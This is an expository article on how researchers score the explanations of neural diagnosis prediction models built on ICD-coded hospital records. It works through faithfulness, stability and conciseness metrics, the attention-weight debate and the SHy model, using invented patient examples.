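# Measuring the Quality of Explanations for Diagnosis Prediction Models

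## What a diagnosis prediction model does and what its explanations look like

Diagnosis prediction models use a patient's past hospital visits to predict the diagnoses that doctors will record at the next one. Most current models are neural networks, and their builders hope to catch health risks early and tailor care to each patient. A prediction alone gives a clinician little to check or dispute, so many models also provide an explanation, such as a weight on each past diagnosis or a few groups of diagnoses that supposedly drove the prediction. Researchers have evaluated the predictions in much the same way for a decade, but they have not agreed on how to evaluate the explanations.

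### The task and its data

Diagnosis prediction models use electronic health records, which store each patient's history of visits, diagnoses, tests and treatments. Hospitals assign each diagnosis a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), chiefly for statistics, reporting and billing. The codes form a tree. In the ninth revision, for example, the branches of 518.8 (other diseases of the lung) include 518.81 (acute respiratory failure) and 518.83 (chronic respiratory failure).

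A diagnosis prediction model represents a patient as a sequence of visits V₁, V₂, …, Vₜ, where each visit is an unordered set of codes. Its target is the set of codes in the next visit, Vₜ₊₁. In practice, the model scores every code in its vocabulary and ranks them from most to least likely. Unlike a doctor making a diagnosis, who sees the patient, the model has only the history of past visits. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) lists the information this excludes, namely the symptoms that bring the patient to hospital, the examination and any new tests. The model also predicts which diagnoses will be recorded, and these overlap with the conditions the patient will have but don't match them exactly.

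The two usual datasets are MIMIC-III and its larger successor MIMIC-IV, public collections of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Research groups filter them differently. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction*, kept 7,493 MIMIC-III patients, who average 2.66 visits each and about 13 codes per visit, with 4,880 distinct codes overall. Their version of MIMIC-IV has 45,250 patients, who average 3.59 visits each and about 10 codes per visit, with 8,402 distinct codes overall. A model therefore often has to choose among thousands of codes using only one or two earlier visits.

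The standard measure is Recall@k, the share of the next visit's codes that appear among the model's k highest-ranked guesses. If the next visit brings ten codes and four of them are in the model's top twenty, Recall@20 is 40%. Good models score close to that. Yu and colleagues report 38.3% on MIMIC-III and 42.7% on MIMIC-IV for their model, SHy. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.7% and 41.2% for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it names a code. Precision, the share of the guesses that prove right, is lower. With lists of twenty codes, Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues reached about 25% on both datasets, so roughly three in four of the listed diagnoses did not appear at the next visit, and many explanations in this field are therefore explanations of wrong predictions.

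### One patient, several explanations

An invented patient, a 67-year-old woman, has had two hospital visits. At the first, her doctors coded type 2 diabetes, hypertension and a sprained ankle. At the second, they coded diabetes again, chronic kidney disease and a urinary tract infection. A model now ranks heart failure near the top of its list of predicted diagnoses for her third visit, and her clinician wants to know why. Depending on the model, the explanation could look like any of the following examples, whose numbers are also invented.

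| Form of explanation | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Weight on every diagnosis | Visit 1: diabetes 0.10, hypertension 0.30, sprained ankle 0.05. Visit 2: diabetes 0.15, kidney disease 0.35, urinary infection 0.05 |
| Weight on every visit | Visit 1: 0.45. Visit 2: 0.55 |
| Contribution of each diagnosis (SHAP) | Average score for heart failure: 0.10. Kidney disease +0.14, hypertension +0.12, diabetes +0.05, urinary infection 0.00, sprained ankle −0.01. This patient's score: 0.40 |
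| Extracted groups | Group A (weight 0.6): diabetes at both visits, kidney disease at visit 2. Group B (weight 0.4): hypertension at visit 1 |
| Written reason | Long-standing diabetes has begun to damage the kidneys, and together with high blood pressure this strains the heart |

The weights in the top two rows are the oldest of these forms of explanation. They come from attention, a neural network component that gives each part of the input a weight and then uses the weighted sum. RETAIN (2016) put a weight on every past diagnosis. Dipole (2017) put one on every visit, and Timeline (2018) went back to single diagnoses and also learned how fast the influence of an old diagnosis fades. All three now serve mainly as baselines. Even the sprained ankle gets a weight, which is one of Yu and colleagues' criticisms of the approach.

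SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) works from outside the model. As *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) explains, it treats a prediction as a cooperative game in which the diagnoses are the players. To find what hypertension contributes, SHAP computes the model's score with and without hypertension for every possible subset of the patient's other diagnoses, then averages the differences. The contributions of all the diagnoses add up to the gap between the patient's score and a base value, the model's average score, which is why the figures in the table run from 0.10 to 0.40.

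Calculating exact SHAP values requires trying every subset of the other diagnoses. Our patient has five distinct diagnoses, so there are 16 subsets to try for each. A patient with thirty would need more than 500 million for each, so practical versions of SHAP approximate. SHAP can also divide credit arbitrarily between inputs that tend to occur together, as Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. This matters particularly for medical records, where conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease tend to occur together.

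Other methods avoid SHAP's averaging to run faster. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, used Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank input to the real record and adds up how strongly the output responds to each code. The computation it needs does not grow with the length of the record. They show the result for a hypothetical asthma patient as a list of coded events, each marked as pushing the prediction up, pushing it down or doing neither. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *X-FEMR*, trained a second, smaller network to imitate a large health-record model and then ran SHAP on the imitation. They acknowledge that the two models do not fully match, so a clinician who reads those attributions learns about the original only indirectly.

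The extracted groups in the table are temporal phenotypes, which are small groups of diagnoses spread over a patient's visits. The SHy model extracts up to five per patient and gives each one a weight. The explanation leaves out diagnoses that fall in no group, such as the ankle diagnosis and the urinary infection here.

Written reasons arrived with large language models. *EviCare* (2026) presents a case study in which the system got five diagnoses right, three of them new to the patient, and attached a medical rationale to its predictions. Prose is probably the easiest of these forms to read quickly, but it has no numbers, so the sentence about our patient's kidneys doesn't show how much the kidneys counted toward the prediction.

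### Self-explaining models and post-hoc methods

These explanations also differ in where they come from. A self-explaining model produces its explanation as part of making the prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, applied after training. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2021), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, split the quality of an explanation into interpretability, meaning how well a human can understand it, and fidelity, meaning how accurately it describes the model. They argue that fidelity is guaranteed by design when the model itself is simple enough to read. The fidelity of a post-hoc explanation has to be established separately.

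A self-explaining model's explanation is guaranteed to show how the model reached its prediction when the model is a points score that a doctor can add up by hand. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. RETAIN is usually classified as self-explaining because it computes its attention weights inside the model, but its output also depends on other quantities, so someone who knew all the weights still could not work out the prediction. Yu and colleagues built SHy to compute its prediction from the groups of diagnoses it extracts, which ties the explanation more closely to the prediction, though a good deal of computation still separates the groups from the final ranking.

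A reader also cannot tell from the wording which kind an explanation is. The sentence in the bottom row of the table could have come from the system of Zhang and colleagues, where the model writes its reasoning first and then predicts a code with that text as input, so the reasoning can influence the prediction. The same sentence could also have come from the system of Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues, where a separate module writes the reasons after the ranking is final and cannot change it.

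### What a score for explanations has to do

Suppose a hospital must choose between two models of similar accuracy and wants the one with better explanations. It needs a score for the quality of explanations, and the score has to meet some ordinary standards of measurement.

One requirement for a score is validity, meaning that it should measure the property it is named after. If a faithfulness score rose whenever an explanation got shorter, whether or not the shorter version matched the model better, it would partly measure brevity.

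It should also be reliable, giving the same answer when someone repeats the measurement on the same model and the same patients. Chance gets in more easily than one might expect. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, makes randomly altered copies of a patient, looks at the model's output on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. A different random draw can yield a different explanation of the same prediction for the same patient, and any score computed from a single draw carries that noise. (An explanation that wobbles is a fault in the explanation, and a score that wobbles is a fault in the score. In practice the one often causes the other.)

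The hospital also has to be able to compare explanations, which is difficult when they take different forms. Yu and colleagues score conciseness by counting the diagnoses in an explanation. This worked for RETAIN and Timeline, but they had to leave Dipole's entry blank because its explanations put weights on whole visits and list no diagnoses. *Explainability in action* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods on health data, reports each of its six metrics only where the metric suits the form of the explanation. This is careful, but it leaves some pairs of methods with no metric in common.

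These problems are less severe for prediction. Recall@k has an agreed meaning, gives the same result each time on a fixed model and test set, and applies to anything that produces a ranking. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare RETAIN and a general-purpose language model with no training on hospital records in a single table. Such comparisons are fair within one paper, but numbers from different papers are not directly comparable. RETAIN's Recall@20 on MIMIC-III is 29.6% in Yu and colleagues and 34.3% in Zhang and colleagues, probably because the two groups prepared the data and tuned the model differently.

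Much of this difficulty comes from having no correct answer to check an explanation against. At our patient's third visit, we will learn whether she has developed heart failure, but we can't learn from her record, then or later, whether the model relied on her kidney problems to make its prediction.

### An open question

Markus and colleagues listed the lack of standardized evaluation among the open problems in explainable AI. A year later, Di Martino and Delmastro found several health studies that applied explanation methods without evaluating the explanations. Yu and colleagues scored SHy on three metrics and named more robust metrics as future work.

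The papers published in 2026 have not settled how to judge explanations. Wang, Song and Wang describe the tools available in anesthesiology for judging predictions. The AUROC measures how well a model separates patients who will have a complication from those who won't, calibration tests check whether one in five patients given a 20% risk actually has the complication, and decision curves show whether acting on the model does more good than harm. For explanations, they write, "no analogous consensus framework exists." They want one to cover fidelity to the model, stability under small changes in the input, comprehensibility to the clinician and agreement with medical knowledge, but note that nobody has set an acceptable threshold for any of these in their field. By their account, the EU's AI Act treats AI for clinical decisions as high-risk and requires documentation of a model's logic, but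 prescribes no method of explanation.

Papers closer to ICD codes report the same problem. *xMICD* (2026), which is about ways of turning a patient's codes into input features, notes the lack of a widely accepted metric for interpretability and instead rates properties such as "readable" and "trackable" as present, partly present or absent. Huang and colleagues call the evaluation of explanations an open challenge. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that no validated instrument captures both technical fidelity and clinical relevance. The closest is CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist that its developers regard as a first step.

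Some of the researchers who complain about the lack of metrics have a stake in the complaint, since they often go on to propose one. Huang and colleagues introduce a ratio of clinically validated events, and Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues grade their written reasons on five dimensions of their own. There are a fair number of metrics, but they rest on different ideas of what a good explanation is.

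Five qualities of explanations recur in work on diagnosis prediction and related areas. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model relied on for a given patient. It is concise and distinct if it contains few diagnoses and its parts overlap little. It is editable if a clinician can change it and the prediction changes accordingly. It is plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge or with what clinicians would cite. It is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026), warns against treating evidence for one such quality as evidence for another.

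## Faithfulness: scoring an explanation by whether it matches the model

The argument for scoring explanations by faithfulness, or how accurately they represent what the model relied on, is that an unfaithful explanation can mislead clinicians even when it is plausible. Suppose a model ranks heart failure high for the woman with diabetes and kidney disease mainly because she has been in hospital twice, but the explanation lists her kidney disease and high blood pressure. A cardiologist would find that list sensible, and would discount the prediction if the kidney diagnosis turned out to be a coding error, even though correcting the code would hardly change the prediction.

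Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process text, insisted on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, they think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario." Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a medical example, in which a clinician reads an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and, misled by an unfaithful one, relies on the model for the wrong reasons. An unfaithful explanation can also lead a developer who is tracing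 the cause of a wrong prediction to fix the wrong thing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should play no part in scoring faithfulness, because nobody can tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They also argue that the score should not depend on whether the prediction was correct, since wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. This suits diagnosis prediction, where most of the listed diagnoses prove wrong. Scoring faithfulness is also practical, because it requires only the model, the records and some computing time. A research group can therefore score explanations for thousands of patients without consulting a doctor.

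The usual test of faithfulness is to change the patient's record, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation would lead a reader to expect. That expectation depends on how the reader interprets the explanation. They might read its weights as estimates of how much the output will change, or read the diagnoses it highlights as diagnoses the output depends on, or as sufficient to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that existing measures differ largely because each tests a different interpretation.

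### Weights as forecasts of change

A hypothetical man has four past diagnoses. A model gives him a 0.60 probability of heart failure at his next visit and assigns a weight to each diagnosis. The last column shows how far that probability falls after deleting each diagnosis in turn and rerunning the model.

| Past diagnosis | Weight | Fall in probability when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.4 | 0.20 |
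| Hypertension | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Asthma | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, scored explanations by correlating these two columns, and Yu and colleagues later brought the measure to diagnosis prediction under the name Faithfulness. If wᵢ is the weight on diagnosis i, dᵢ is the fall when it goes, and w̄ and d̄ are the averages, the score is the Pearson correlation:

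r = Σ(wᵢ − w̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]

The score r runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For this patient, the numerator is 0.0245 and the denominator is 0.0341, so r is about 0.72. The explanation correctly ranks kidney disease first and asthma last, but it gives hypertension too much weight. Swapping the weights on hypertension and diabetes would raise the score to 0.95.

With only two weights to compare, the correlation is either 1 or −1, or undefined if the two weights or the two falls in probability are equal. A diagnosis prediction model also outputs thousands of probabilities, so whoever applies the measure must choose whether to track one predicted diagnosis, the top twenty or the whole list. How to remove a feature depends on the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed theirs to add up a few terms, each a feature multiplied by a coefficient, so they could remove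 a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. Most models do not allow this, so testers have to alter the input, and a model may behave oddly on a record unlike any in its training data.

Correlation also ignores the size of the weights. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that does not:

Infidelity = E[(w·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

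Here x is the patient's record written as a row of ones and zeros, f is the model's output, and I is a randomly chosen change to the record. The term w·I is the change in output predicted from the weights, which for deleted diagnoses is the sum of their weights. The measure squares the difference between the predicted and actual changes in output, then averages over many random changes (the E), so lower is better and zero is perfect.

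If each change deletes one of the man's four diagnoses, chosen with equal probability, infidelity is 0.034. Halving every weight lowers infidelity to about 0.005 and leaves the correlation at 0.72. Attention weights usually add up to 1, but the four falls in the table add up to only 0.33, so attention weights would do badly on infidelity here even if they were exactly proportional to the falls.

The choice of which changes to average over can also determine which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each the best possible explanation under some choice of changes. When the changes remove one input at a time, the best explanation is the fall in the model's output for each input. When the changes are vanishingly small, it is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each input. For one particular random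 mixture of subsets, it is the Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, so a study that used that mixture to compare SHAP with other methods would have decided the result in advance.

### What the prediction needs and what is enough for it

Many explanations pick out a few diagnoses and leave the rest unmentioned. For these, the standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. With p(x) for the model's probability on the full input and R for the selected parts, the two measures are:

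Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Suppose the explanation for the man with four diagnoses selects the two with the highest weights, kidney disease and hypertension. Removing them lowers the predicted probability of heart failure from 0.60 to 0.38, so comprehensiveness is 0.22. Keeping only those two gives a probability of 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Either score can be negative, which happens when removing part of the input raises the predicted probability.

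A good score on either sufficiency or comprehensiveness does not imply a good score on the other. If a patient's record contains three diagnoses and any one of them alone would produce the same prediction, an explanation that names only one has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

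Both measures need a list of selected parts, and an explanation made of weights does not supply one until somebody decides where to cut. DeYoung and colleagues cut at the average length of the passages that people had marked, which lets human judgment back in by a side door. Their alternative is to try several cuts and average. The idea goes back to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, who ranked the regions of a photograph by the importance a method gave them, spoiled the regions in that order and watched the model's confidence. A good ranking makes confidence fall early and steeply. The resulting score is the area over the perturbation curve. In DeYoung and colleagues' version it is:

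AOPC = 1/(B + 1) × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without Rₖ)], with k running from 0 to B

Rₖ contains the top-ranked parts up to cut k and is empty at k = 0. The hypothetical patient shows how a better ranking raises the score. Deleting his top one, two and three diagnoses by weight lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.22 and an assumed 0.32, so the score is (0 + 0.20 + 0.22 + 0.32)/4, or 0.185. If the explanation had ranked diabetes above hypertension, and if the effects of the two deletions add up, the middle figure would be 0.30 and the score 0.205.

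DeYoung and colleagues set thresholds at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. These thresholds do not carry over to hospital records, since for a patient with twenty past diagnoses, 1% is less than one diagnosis. Researchers in diagnosis prediction have to choose their own thresholds, and scores computed with different thresholds are not comparable.

Some models have one part that selects from the input and another that predicts from that selection alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as faithful by construction and do not score their faithfulness. That seems right for sufficiency, but it leaves open why the first part made its selection and how the second part used it. Jacovi and Goldberg would still test these models, because they hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as post-hoc explanations.

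When an explanation is itself a model, the natural check is whether its predictions match those of the model it explains. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) applies this check to DR-CAML, a neural network that assigns ICD codes to hospital discharge summaries. The researchers trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to reproduce DR-CAML's probabilities. On unseen summaries, these models' predictions correlated with DR-CAML's at 0.79, compared with −0.20 for ordinary linear models trained on the true codes. But two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, so agreement is weaker evidence about how DR-CAML works than about what it will predict.

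### Stability

Similar patients with similar predictions should get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this requirement to an assumption that many researchers make without stating it, that a model's reasoning is similar when it gives similar predictions for similar inputs. If the explanations for two such patients are far apart, at least one is probably wrong.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by looking for the worst case. Around a patient x they search for the nearby patient x′ whose explanation differs most, relative to how much the records differ:

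L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖w(x) − w(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and a lower ratio is better. For example, the weights for the woman from the first set of explanations, added up across visits, are 0.25 for diabetes, 0.30 for hypertension, 0.05 for sprained ankle, 0.35 for kidney disease and 0.05 for urinary infection. A second patient has the same record without the sprained ankle, so the distance between the two records is 1. If the second patient's weights are 0.26, 0.32, 0, 0.37 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.06. If they are 0.60, 0.10, 0, 0.25 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.42, a large change in the explanation for a difference of one minor diagnosis.

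Searching for the worst neighbor is difficult with methods such as LIME and SHAP because each candidate requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 40 tries for LIME and 200 for the other methods. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) drew 20 slightly altered copies of each case in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, a benchmark on 32 tabular datasets, and reported the average and largest change in the explanation. Slight alterations make sense for a blood pressure reading but less sense for diagnosis codes, which a record either has or lacks. For such inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing each case with its near neighbors in the real data. When explanations are groups rather than weights, one can measure how much the groups overlap, much as *SelfExplain* (2021) did with the phrases a text classifier extracted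 for similar sentences.

Popular explanation methods do poorly on stability. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the model's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations shifted visibly. LIME and SHAP were among the least stable. Explanations from their own model were far more stable, partly because they had trained it for stability.

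Stability does not guarantee faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for every patient is perfectly stable but conveys nothing. And if a sprained ankle sharply changes the model's prediction, a faithful explanation should change sharply too. However, they found that averaging an explanation over a small neighborhood of similar inputs made it more stable and usually also lowered its infidelity.

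### The dispute over attention weights

RETAIN, Dipole and Timeline all offer attention weights as explanations, so the debate over attention that began in research on text models in 2019 applies directly to diagnosis prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, such as the drop in output when one word is removed. They also tested whether different weights would change the prediction, first by shuffling the weights and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that they found no consistent correlation between attention weights and the other measures, and that many alternative weights gave similar outputs. A clinician shown one set of weights would have no particular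 reason to prefer it to the others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had varied the attention weights separately from the network that computes them. In a trained model the weights cannot vary freely, because they depend on the same parameters as the rest of the model. A fairer test is to train a complete second model that copies the first model's predictions while producing different weights, and they showed that such models exist. However, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the contrived weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, so the learned weights seem to carry some information. According to *Attention, please!* (2021), Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the dataset, the model and the definition of explanation.

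Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness by degree, for a given task or range of inputs, and asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful there. They thought it was unproductive to argue over whether an explanation is faithful or not, because every explanation simplifies the model and a critic can always find some input on which the two differ. In diagnosis prediction, this could mean trusting a method for patients with long records but not for patients with one earlier visit.

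Most evidence since then suggests that attention is not a very faithful explanation. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, attention had lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME on all seven datasets. On the fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037, compared with 0.212 for LIME and 0.034 for a random ordering of the words. Yet on five of the seven datasets, attention came closest to the passages that people had marked, so it was often the most plausible of the three methods and the least faithful. LIME may have scored higher partly because it builds its explanations by altering the input, as the test does, but that would not explain why attention did little better than chance.

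DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because attention weights apply to a network's internal representations of words, which already contain information from the surrounding words. Similarly, in a model that reads a patient's visits in order, the representation of the second visit already contains information from the first, so a high weight on the second visit need not mean that the diagnoses recorded there mattered.

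*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that training a look-alike model produced different attention weights for text classification, but not for question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The counterexamples may therefore be specific to some tasks. But *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studied language models told not to use a certain word, found that the share of attention on that word was 0.011 when the models used it and 0.012 when they avoided it. The paper treats attention as a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model used it.

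For diagnosis prediction, Yu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.19 for RETAIN, 0.25 for Timeline and 0.30 for Dipole, against 0.59 for their own model, SHy. The correlations for the first three are so low that a doctor could not use the weights to guess how the prediction would change if a diagnosis were missing. *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration* (Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that represent biomedical data as networks, still classes attention as a form of inherent interpretability.

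### A test on admission notes

Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, applied a removal test to a clinical model, ProtoPatient. Its task differs slightly from forecasting the next visit. It reads the note a doctor writes when a patient arrives in intensive care and predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses the patient will have at discharge. For each diagnosis, the model assigns attention weights to the words of the note, uses those weights to combine the words, and compares the result with a learned prototype, a kind of typical patient with that diagnosis. A closer match gives a higher prediction. The words with the most weight serve as the explanation.

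The test masks the top 10% of words by weight, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. At each step it records the AUROC, which measures how well the model still picks out patients with the diagnosis. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because it means performance fell quickly once the highest-weighted words were masked. Van Aken and colleagues compared ProtoPatient with four post-hoc methods, including LIME, applied to PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical articles. ProtoPatient had the lowest score on all three diagnoses they tried: sepsis, brain hemorrhage and pneumonia. The test needs no doctors, but it takes so much computation that they limited it to these three.

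The ProtoPatient paper takes the result as proof that its highlights are more faithful, but the comparison can't prove this because the post-hoc explanations belong to a different model. If ProtoPatient is more fragile when words go missing, its score would be low whatever the quality of its highlights. Masking words at random in both models would show how much of the gap comes from fragility. ProtoPatient was more accurate across all 1,266 diagnoses, with an average AUROC of about 87% against 83%, so its curve probably had further to fall, which counts in its favor.

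The other difficulty is that AUROC depends on the patients' actual diagnoses, and Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep correct answers of this kind out of faithfulness scores. If the model relies on a misleading word, such as "fever" in the notes of patients who turn out not to have sepsis, an explanation that highlights the word is faithful. But masking the word improves the AUROC, which makes the explanation look worse. Measuring the change in the model's predicted probability, as comprehensiveness does, would avoid the problem.

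## Conciseness and distinctness: scoring an explanation by its form

A faithful explanation can still be too long to use. MIMIC-III patients have 17.7 past diagnoses on average, and RETAIN and Timeline put a weight on every one. Yu and colleagues object that such an explanation filters nothing out. They also object that it takes the same form for every patient, so a clinician can't quickly see which combination of illnesses sets one patient apart from another. They propose showing a few small groups of diagnoses chosen for each patient, and they score these groups on conciseness (how few diagnoses they contain) and distinctness (how little they overlap).

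Conciseness and distinctness can be measured from the explanation alone, without running the model. This makes them quick to compute, but it also means that five diagnoses picked at random would score as well as five that the model relied on.

### How SHy builds its explanation

Yu and colleagues' model, SHy, first turns each patient's record into a hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two points, so showing that 13 diagnoses occurred together takes 78 links, one for each pair. A hypergraph link can join any number of points, so SHy makes each diagnosis a point and each visit a single link joining all its diagnoses. This also saves memory, because an ordinary graph of MIMIC-III's 4,880 codes would need a table of about 24 million entries per patient, while the hypergraph needs one column of 4,880 entries per visit.

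The model then adapts its representation of each diagnosis to the patient through message passing. Each diagnosis starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same for every patient. The model averages the embeddings of the diagnoses in a visit to get an embedding for the visit, then updates each diagnosis's embedding using the visits that contain it. After two rounds, diabetes has a different embedding in the woman with kidney disease than in a patient with no other diagnoses.

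Next, SHy adds diagnoses that the doctors may have failed to record, such as a chronic condition without symptoms. It compares every diagnosis with every visit and adds the closest matches, up to a set share of the record's length. The woman's doctors coded hypertension at her first visit but not at her second, so SHy might add it to the second. (When Yu and colleagues hid a quarter of the diagnoses in MIMIC-III, the phenotypes recovered only about 5% of them.)

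Five extractors then process the enlarged record in parallel. Each assigns a probability to every pair of a diagnosis and a visit, and keeps or drops the pair based on that probability. The pairs an extractor keeps form one temporal phenotype.

Finally, a recurrent network reads each phenotype visit by visit, and SHy uses the result to score every diagnosis code. It also gives each phenotype a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction is the weighted sum of the phenotypes' scores:

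ŷ = Σₖ αₖ ŷₖ

Here αₖ is the weight of phenotype k and ŷₖ is its list of scores. If there were only two phenotypes, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and heart failure scores of 0.05 and 0.02, the model's score for heart failure would be 0.038.

### The penalties that shape it

When Yu and colleagues trained SHy for accuracy alone, the five phenotypes in its explanations together contained 103.6 diagnoses on average, almost six times as many as the record, because each phenotype was nearly a copy of the whole enlarged record. They therefore added three penalties to the training objective.

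One penalty makes the phenotypes retain information about the patient. A second network tries to rebuild the original record from the phenotypes, and the penalty grows with its errors. Yu and colleagues call this the fidelity objective, which is confusing because Markus and colleagues used "fidelity" for how accurately an explanation describes the model. Yu and colleagues' usage goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who wanted the concepts in an explanation to preserve the relevant information in the input. SHy's objective compares the phenotypes only with the record, not with the prediction, so it could reward a phenotype that the prediction hardly depends on. Adding it nonetheless raised the faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.59.

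A penalty on overlap keeps the phenotypes apart. For each visit, let B be a table with a row for every diagnosis and a column for every phenotype, with a 1 wherever the phenotype keeps the diagnosis and a 0 elsewhere. The penalty is:

‖I − BᵀB‖

BᵀB is a small square table with one row and one column per phenotype. Its diagonal counts the diagnoses that each phenotype keeps at that visit, and the other entries count the diagnoses that two phenotypes share. I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Suppose the woman's explanation consists of these two phenotypes:

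| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotype A | Diabetes | Diabetes, kidney disease |
| Phenotype B | Hypertension | Kidney disease, urinary infection |

The penalty for visit 1 is zero. At visit 2, BᵀB has 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, and the penalty is 2. Dropping kidney disease from phenotype B removes the overlap but only lowers the penalty to 1, because phenotype A still has two diagnoses at that visit. The penalty is zero only when the phenotypes share no diagnoses and each has exactly one diagnosis per visit.

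The remaining penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared phenotype weights, minus the standard deviation of the weights. With five phenotypes, it is 0.45 when the weights are equal and 0.60 when one phenotype has all the weight. It is lowest, at 0.40, for a moderate spread, such as one weight of 0.40 and four of 0.15. Without this penalty, SHy put all the weight on a single phenotype for most patients, but it scored better on all of Yu and colleagues' explanation measures than it did with the penalty.

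### Counting diagnoses and counting overlap

Yu and colleagues call their count of diagnoses Complexity. A diagnosis that appears in two phenotypes counts twice, and a lower score is better.

A plain count treats a weight of 0.35 and a weight of 0.05 alike. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a version that takes the sizes of the weights into account. It converts each weight to a share pᵢ of the total, ignoring minus signs, and computes the entropy of the shares:

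Complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

The score is zero when one diagnosis has all the weight and highest when all the weights are equal. The woman's six attention weights of 0.10, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.05 score 1.54, not far below the maximum of 1.79 for six weights. If kidney disease had a weight of 0.90 and the other five entries 0.02 each, the score would be 0.49, although the count would still be six. *FACE* (2025), which explains neural networks through the concepts they have learned, uses the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. A higher index means a simpler explanation, and these two sets of weights would score 0.38 and 0.73.

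*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, cautions that entropy is easy to compute but may not match what people think of as complex. It also describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez, the smallest number of features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. Computing this measure requires the model, so it lacks the main convenience of scoring by form.

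Conciseness can also conflict with stability. Averaging explanations tends to make them more stable, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that the average can be more complex than any of the original explanations. If one explanation puts all its weight on diabetes and another puts it all on hypertension, each has an entropy of zero, but their average splits the weight evenly and has the highest entropy possible for two diagnoses.

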